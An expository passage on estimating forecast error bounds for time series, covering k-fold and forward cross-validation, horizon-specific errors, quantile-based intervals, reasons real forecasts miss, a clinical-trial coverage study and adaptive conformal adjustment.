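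Bergmeir and colleagues point out that the condition holds, for example, when a model contains a more suitable one as a special case, which is common in machine learning. In their simulations and a real example, k-fold compared favourably with testing only on the last part of the series.

The condition fails if the model leaves out something important. If sales peak every December but the model uses only the previous month's sales, its errors will follow a yearly pattern. Caceres and Hyndman, who wrote a function for this kind of cross-validation in the statistical language R, warn that cross-validated errors can then be too small and should not be used. Their function includes a Ljung–Box test, which checks whether errors at different times are correlated. R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016) recommends the method for any model whose predictors are past values of the outcome,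 but does not mention correlated errors.

*A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports that some bias remains even under favourable conditions. One reason to expect this is that removing a row leaves its outcome in the training data as a predictor in later rows. A single value matters less in a long series, so the bias should be worst in short ones.

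The result also applies only to purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. This excludes a sales model that uses price and advertising. It also excludes a model that forecasts 12 months ahead directly, because its errors for neighbouring months are correlated even when the model is correct, since many of the same shocks affect both errors.

### Forward cross-validation

Forward cross-validation avoids these problems by imitating the real forecast. Every model learns from earlier data and predicts later data. With 120 months of sales, the steps might be:

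1. Fit the model to the first 60 months.
2. Forecast each of the next 12 months and record the 12 errors separately.
3. Move forward one month, refit the model and forecast again.
4. Continue until the data run out.
5. Fit the model to the latest data and make the real forecast. Set the bound for $h$ months ahead from the $h$-month errors only.

According to Chatfield, Williams and Goodman (1971) added one observation to the training data at each step and took their interval limits directly from the sorted errors instead of assuming a normal distribution. Lee and Scholtes's method instead uses a training window of fixed length. *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models*, an empirical comparison of ways to estimate forecasting accuracy, found no consensus on the best approach for dependent data.

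The horizons need separate errors because errors usually build up over time. Chatfield gives a formula for exponential smoothing, a method that averages the latest observation, with weight $\alpha$, and the previous forecast. If its one-step errors are uncorrelated and have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance $h$ steps ahead is

$$\left[1 + (h-1)\alpha^2\right]\sigma^2.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3 and the one-month errors have a standard deviation of 7.98 units. The 95% margin is 13.1 units for next month and 18.5 units for a year ahead. A popular shortcut multiplies the one-step variance by the number of steps ahead, $h$, which would give 45.5 units for a year ahead. Chatfield warns against it because it is correct only for a random walk, a series whose changes are pure noise. Errors also don't always grow steadily, and with some seasonal methods they are larger near a seasonal peak than in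 a later, quieter month.

Measuring the errors at each horizon avoids such formulas, but there is little evidence at long horizons. The 120-month example has 60 errors for forecasts one month ahead and 49 for forecasts 12 months ahead. Those 49 forecasts overlap heavily, and only five cover separate years. Chatfield notes that standard deviations estimated for long horizons can be unreliable and may even fall as the horizon grows. He suggests averaging them over neighbouring horizons.

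### A model's average error over the next few periods

Forward cross-validation does not help if the forecaster then calculates the wrong interval. A common choice is the average of the $K$ window scores plus or minus a multiple of their standard error:

$$\bar E \pm 1.645\,\frac{s_E}{\sqrt K}.$$

One simulation tested this nominal 90% interval on 500 series with correlated noise. Each series has 1,000 time steps and 20 predictors, four of which affect the outcome. The noise at each step is half the previous step's noise plus a new random amount. A linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero is trained on the latest 40 steps and forecasts the next 20. The interval contained the model's actual average error over those 20 steps in only 12.8% of the series. It contained the expected error, the average over all series the process might produce, in 78.0%.

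These figures differ widely because they measure the uncertainty of different quantities. The standard error shrinks as $K$ grows, but the average error over the next 20 steps stays just as variable.

A longer version of the simulation, with 2,000 steps per series, compares possible corrections. The actual value should be above the upper end of each interval 5% of the time.

| Nominal 90% interval | Coverage of the next 20 steps' average error | Upper end too low for that error | Coverage of the expected error | Average width |
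|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual standard error | 11% | 39% | 77% | 0.24 |
| Standard error corrected for correlation | 14% | 38% | 86% | 0.29 |
| Standard deviation, not divided by $\sqrt K$ | 91% | 8% | 100% | 2.91 |
| Quantile method | 88% | 6% | 100% | 2.75 |

The usual interval is about a twelfth as wide as the one using the standard deviation. For a normally distributed error, an interval 12 times too narrow would have about 11% coverage, which matches the simulation. Division by $\sqrt K$ therefore explains almost all of the low coverage for the next 20 steps.

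Much of the smaller shortfall in coverage for the expected error comes from correlation between the scores of windows close together in time. The correction adds the estimated covariances between nearby scores, which raises coverage from 77% to 86%.

Using the standard deviation gives about the right total coverage, but its upper end fails too often because average errors are skewed. They cannot fall below zero but can be very large. The quantile method, called quantile-based forward cross-validation, does not assume a normal shape:

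1. At many points in the past, fit the model to one window and measure its average error on the steps just after it. This is the validation error.
2. Refit the model to the latest data available at that point and measure its average error on the following steps. This is the test error.
3. Fit two lines that predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of the test error from the validation error.
4. Insert the most recent validation error into both lines to get the interval.

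The fitting procedure for the upper line penalizes an underestimate 19 times as heavily as an equally large overestimate, which pushes the line up to the 95th percentile. If the series is stationary and ergodic and the percentiles follow lines of this kind, coverage approaches 90% as the series grows.

The method is most useful when difficult periods last for a while, because a high recent error then predicts a high future error. In a version of the simulation with smoother noise and forecasts of only five steps, the method's intervals had 90% coverage and an average width of 4.59, compared with 6.99 for intervals based on the standard deviation.

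Its main drawback is that it needs a lot of data. Coverage was close to nominal only in series longer than about 1,000 steps, or more than 80 years of monthly sales. The interval is also for the model's average error, not for sales in a particular month.

### Why real forecasts miss more often

Real series can change in ways that the simulated ones did not. Chatfield reports that, in practice, more than 5% of later observations typically fall outside 95% intervals, and lists five possible reasons:

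- The errors are skewed or heavy-tailed, or the data contain mistakes.
- The model needs future values of its predictors, which the forecaster also has to forecast.
- The forecaster has chosen the wrong model.
- The model's coefficients are estimates.
- The process changes, either during the period of the data or afterwards.

Forward held-out errors include the effect of estimating coefficients, and the effect of a wrong model if it was just as wrong in the past. They include uncertainty about predictors only if the past forecasts used the information available at the time. If the manufacturer tests its model with the advertising budgets it actually spent but forecasts with planned ones, its held-out errors will be too small. Past errors also can't include the effect of a change that has not happened yet.

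Errors on the fitting data are an even worse guide to the size of later errors. When Chatfield and a colleague fitted neural networks to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers, the standard deviation of one-step errors was typically about twice as large on the later test data as on the fitting data. The ratio was even larger for the more complicated networks, which fitted the earlier data better but forecast worse.

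Choosing a single model can hide even more uncertainty. Chatfield describes Draper's study of ten economic models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. Their forecasts often differed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total variance came from uncertainty about the future given the chosen model. If that is right, the standard deviation should have been about 2.2 times what a single model would give. With normal errors, a "95%" interval from a single model would then have about 62% coverage.

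Chatfield recommends 90% or perhaps 80% intervals rather than 95% ones because they depend less on the tails. He also advises forecasters to state that they assume the future will be like the past. He thinks no method is likely to succeed after a sudden structural change.

### Later trials and unseen disease areas

In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) tested how such changes affect an interval built from five folds of registered clinical trials. The model predicted the difference between the treatment and comparison groups in the proportion of patients who reached the trial's main endpoint. Some trials provide several comparisons, so Koyun kept each trial within a single fold. Otherwise a model could have trained on one comparison and predicted another that shared patients with it.

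Koyun used the ordinary interval from sorted absolute errors, which has no worst-case guarantee, at a nominal level of 90%.

| Test cases | Comparisons | Coverage | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other trials from the training period | 640 | 90.6% | 0.124 |
| Trials with results posted in 2023 or later | 878 | 87.4% | 0.130 |
| Unseen area: heart and metabolic disease | 254 | 94.9% | 0.085 |
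| Unseen area: cancer | 450 | 94.9% | 0.099 |
| Unseen area: neurology and psychiatry | 253 | 91.3% | 0.124 |
| Unseen area: infectious disease | 727 | 88.3% | 0.126 |
| Unseen area: immune and inflammatory disease | 874 | 84.3% | 0.158 |
| Unseen area: all other conditions | 1,456 | 80.4% | 0.164 |

Coverage was only slightly lower on later trials. Its 95% confidence interval there runs from 84.7% to 89.9%, so a small shortfall is likely, but chance could explain much of the difference from the 90.6% coverage on similar trials. When Koyun fitted the model to half of the trials and took the errors from the other half, coverage was 88.9% on similar trials and 88.8% on later ones.

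Coverage fell further in unseen disease areas, to about 86% for all six combined. The intervals were about equally wide in every area, and coverage was lowest where errors were largest. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from differences in the spread of errors between areas, which would also affect a pooled interval in familiar areas. Intervals that varied in width with the predicted size of the error did not solve the problem, with coverage of 84.5% on later trials and between 77% and 91% in unseen areas.

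Even so, the held-out errors estimated the uncertainty much better than language models did when Koyun asked them for 90% intervals on the later trials. The largest model's intervals covered about 70% of outcomes, and the smaller models' covered between 58% and 63%. Similarly, Chatfield reports that intervals based on human judgment are generally too narrow.

The intervals in this study were also wide, averaging 0.56 on later trials. A forecast of no difference between the groups would have had an interval extending roughly 28 percentage points in either direction.

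### Bounds that adjust after misses

A forecaster who makes many forecasts in sequence can use each result to correct the next bound. Adaptive conformal methods do this without assuming that the series is stationary. In a simple version for a 95% upper bound, the forecaster adds an adjustment $\theta_t$ to the usual margin. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the outcome stays below the bound and 0 if it does not. After each outcome, the adjustment becomes

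$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \gamma\,(0.95 - c_t),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the steps. With $\gamma = 2$ units, a miss raises the next bound by 1.9 units and a success lowers it by 0.1. The adjustment stays level only if there are 19 successes for every miss.

Adding up the changes over $T$ forecasts gives the average coverage exactly:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = 0.95 - \frac{\theta_{T+1}-\theta_1}{\gamma T}.$$

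If $\theta$ stays within fixed limits, the last term shrinks towards zero. The method keeps $\theta$ within such limits by making the bound infinite when $\theta$ is very high, so the next outcome cannot exceed it, and lower than any possible outcome when $\theta$ is very low, so the next outcome must exceed it. Average coverage therefore approaches 95% for any sequence of outcomes. With $\gamma = 2$, if $\theta$ has risen by 10 units after 200 forecasts, coverage so far is 92.5%.

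The bound can be slow to recover from a sudden change in the errors. Suppose the standard deviation of the manufacturer's monthly errors doubles from 7.98 to 15.96 units. The bound, 13.1 units above the forecast, now covers only 79% of outcomes and needs to rise by 13.1 units. With $\gamma = 2$, it would take roughly three years to rise by half that amount. With $\gamma = 20$, it would take three or four months, but every miss would raise the bound by 19 units, even when the errors had not changed. Longer horizons add a delay, because the forecaster must wait a year to learn whether a 12-month forecast missed.

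Adaptive adjustment has brought coverage close to the nominal level on real series where the quantile method alone missed it. For forecasts of share-price volatility over the next seven days, with data from 2005 to 2023, nominal 90% intervals for the forecasting model's average error had about 85% coverage for Nvidia, BlackBerry and Fannie Mae without adjustment, and about 90% with it. For French electricity prices from 2016 to 2019, past price spikes made the unadjusted intervals too wide, and adjustment lowered coverage to about 90%.

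But a long-run average guarantees nothing about the next forecast. A useless method could achieve 95% average coverage by setting an infinite bound in 19 of every 20 months and an impossibly low one in the other. In a less extreme case, a bound might cover every outcome in quiet months and 90% of outcomes in volatile ones. If the two kinds of month are equally common, average coverage is 95%, but the manufacturer runs out of stock in 10% of volatile months, twice as often as it planned.

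*Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) therefore also measures coverage within short stretches of time and takes the root mean square of the deviations from the nominal level. In the example of quiet and volatile months, the result is five percentage points, although average coverage equals the nominal level.

Coverage over time also differs from coverage across many series at one moment. Lin and Trivedi (2022), in *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments*, distinguish the two for groups of similar series, such as the medical records of many patients. A manufacturer could have 95% coverage across its 1,000 products every month even if the same 50 products exceeded their bounds each time. Lin and Trivedi adjust the error percentile used for each series as results come in, and in their experiments this generally improved coverage over time without losing coverage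 across series. A single launch has no earlier results to adjust to, so its first bound has to come entirely from the errors on other products.
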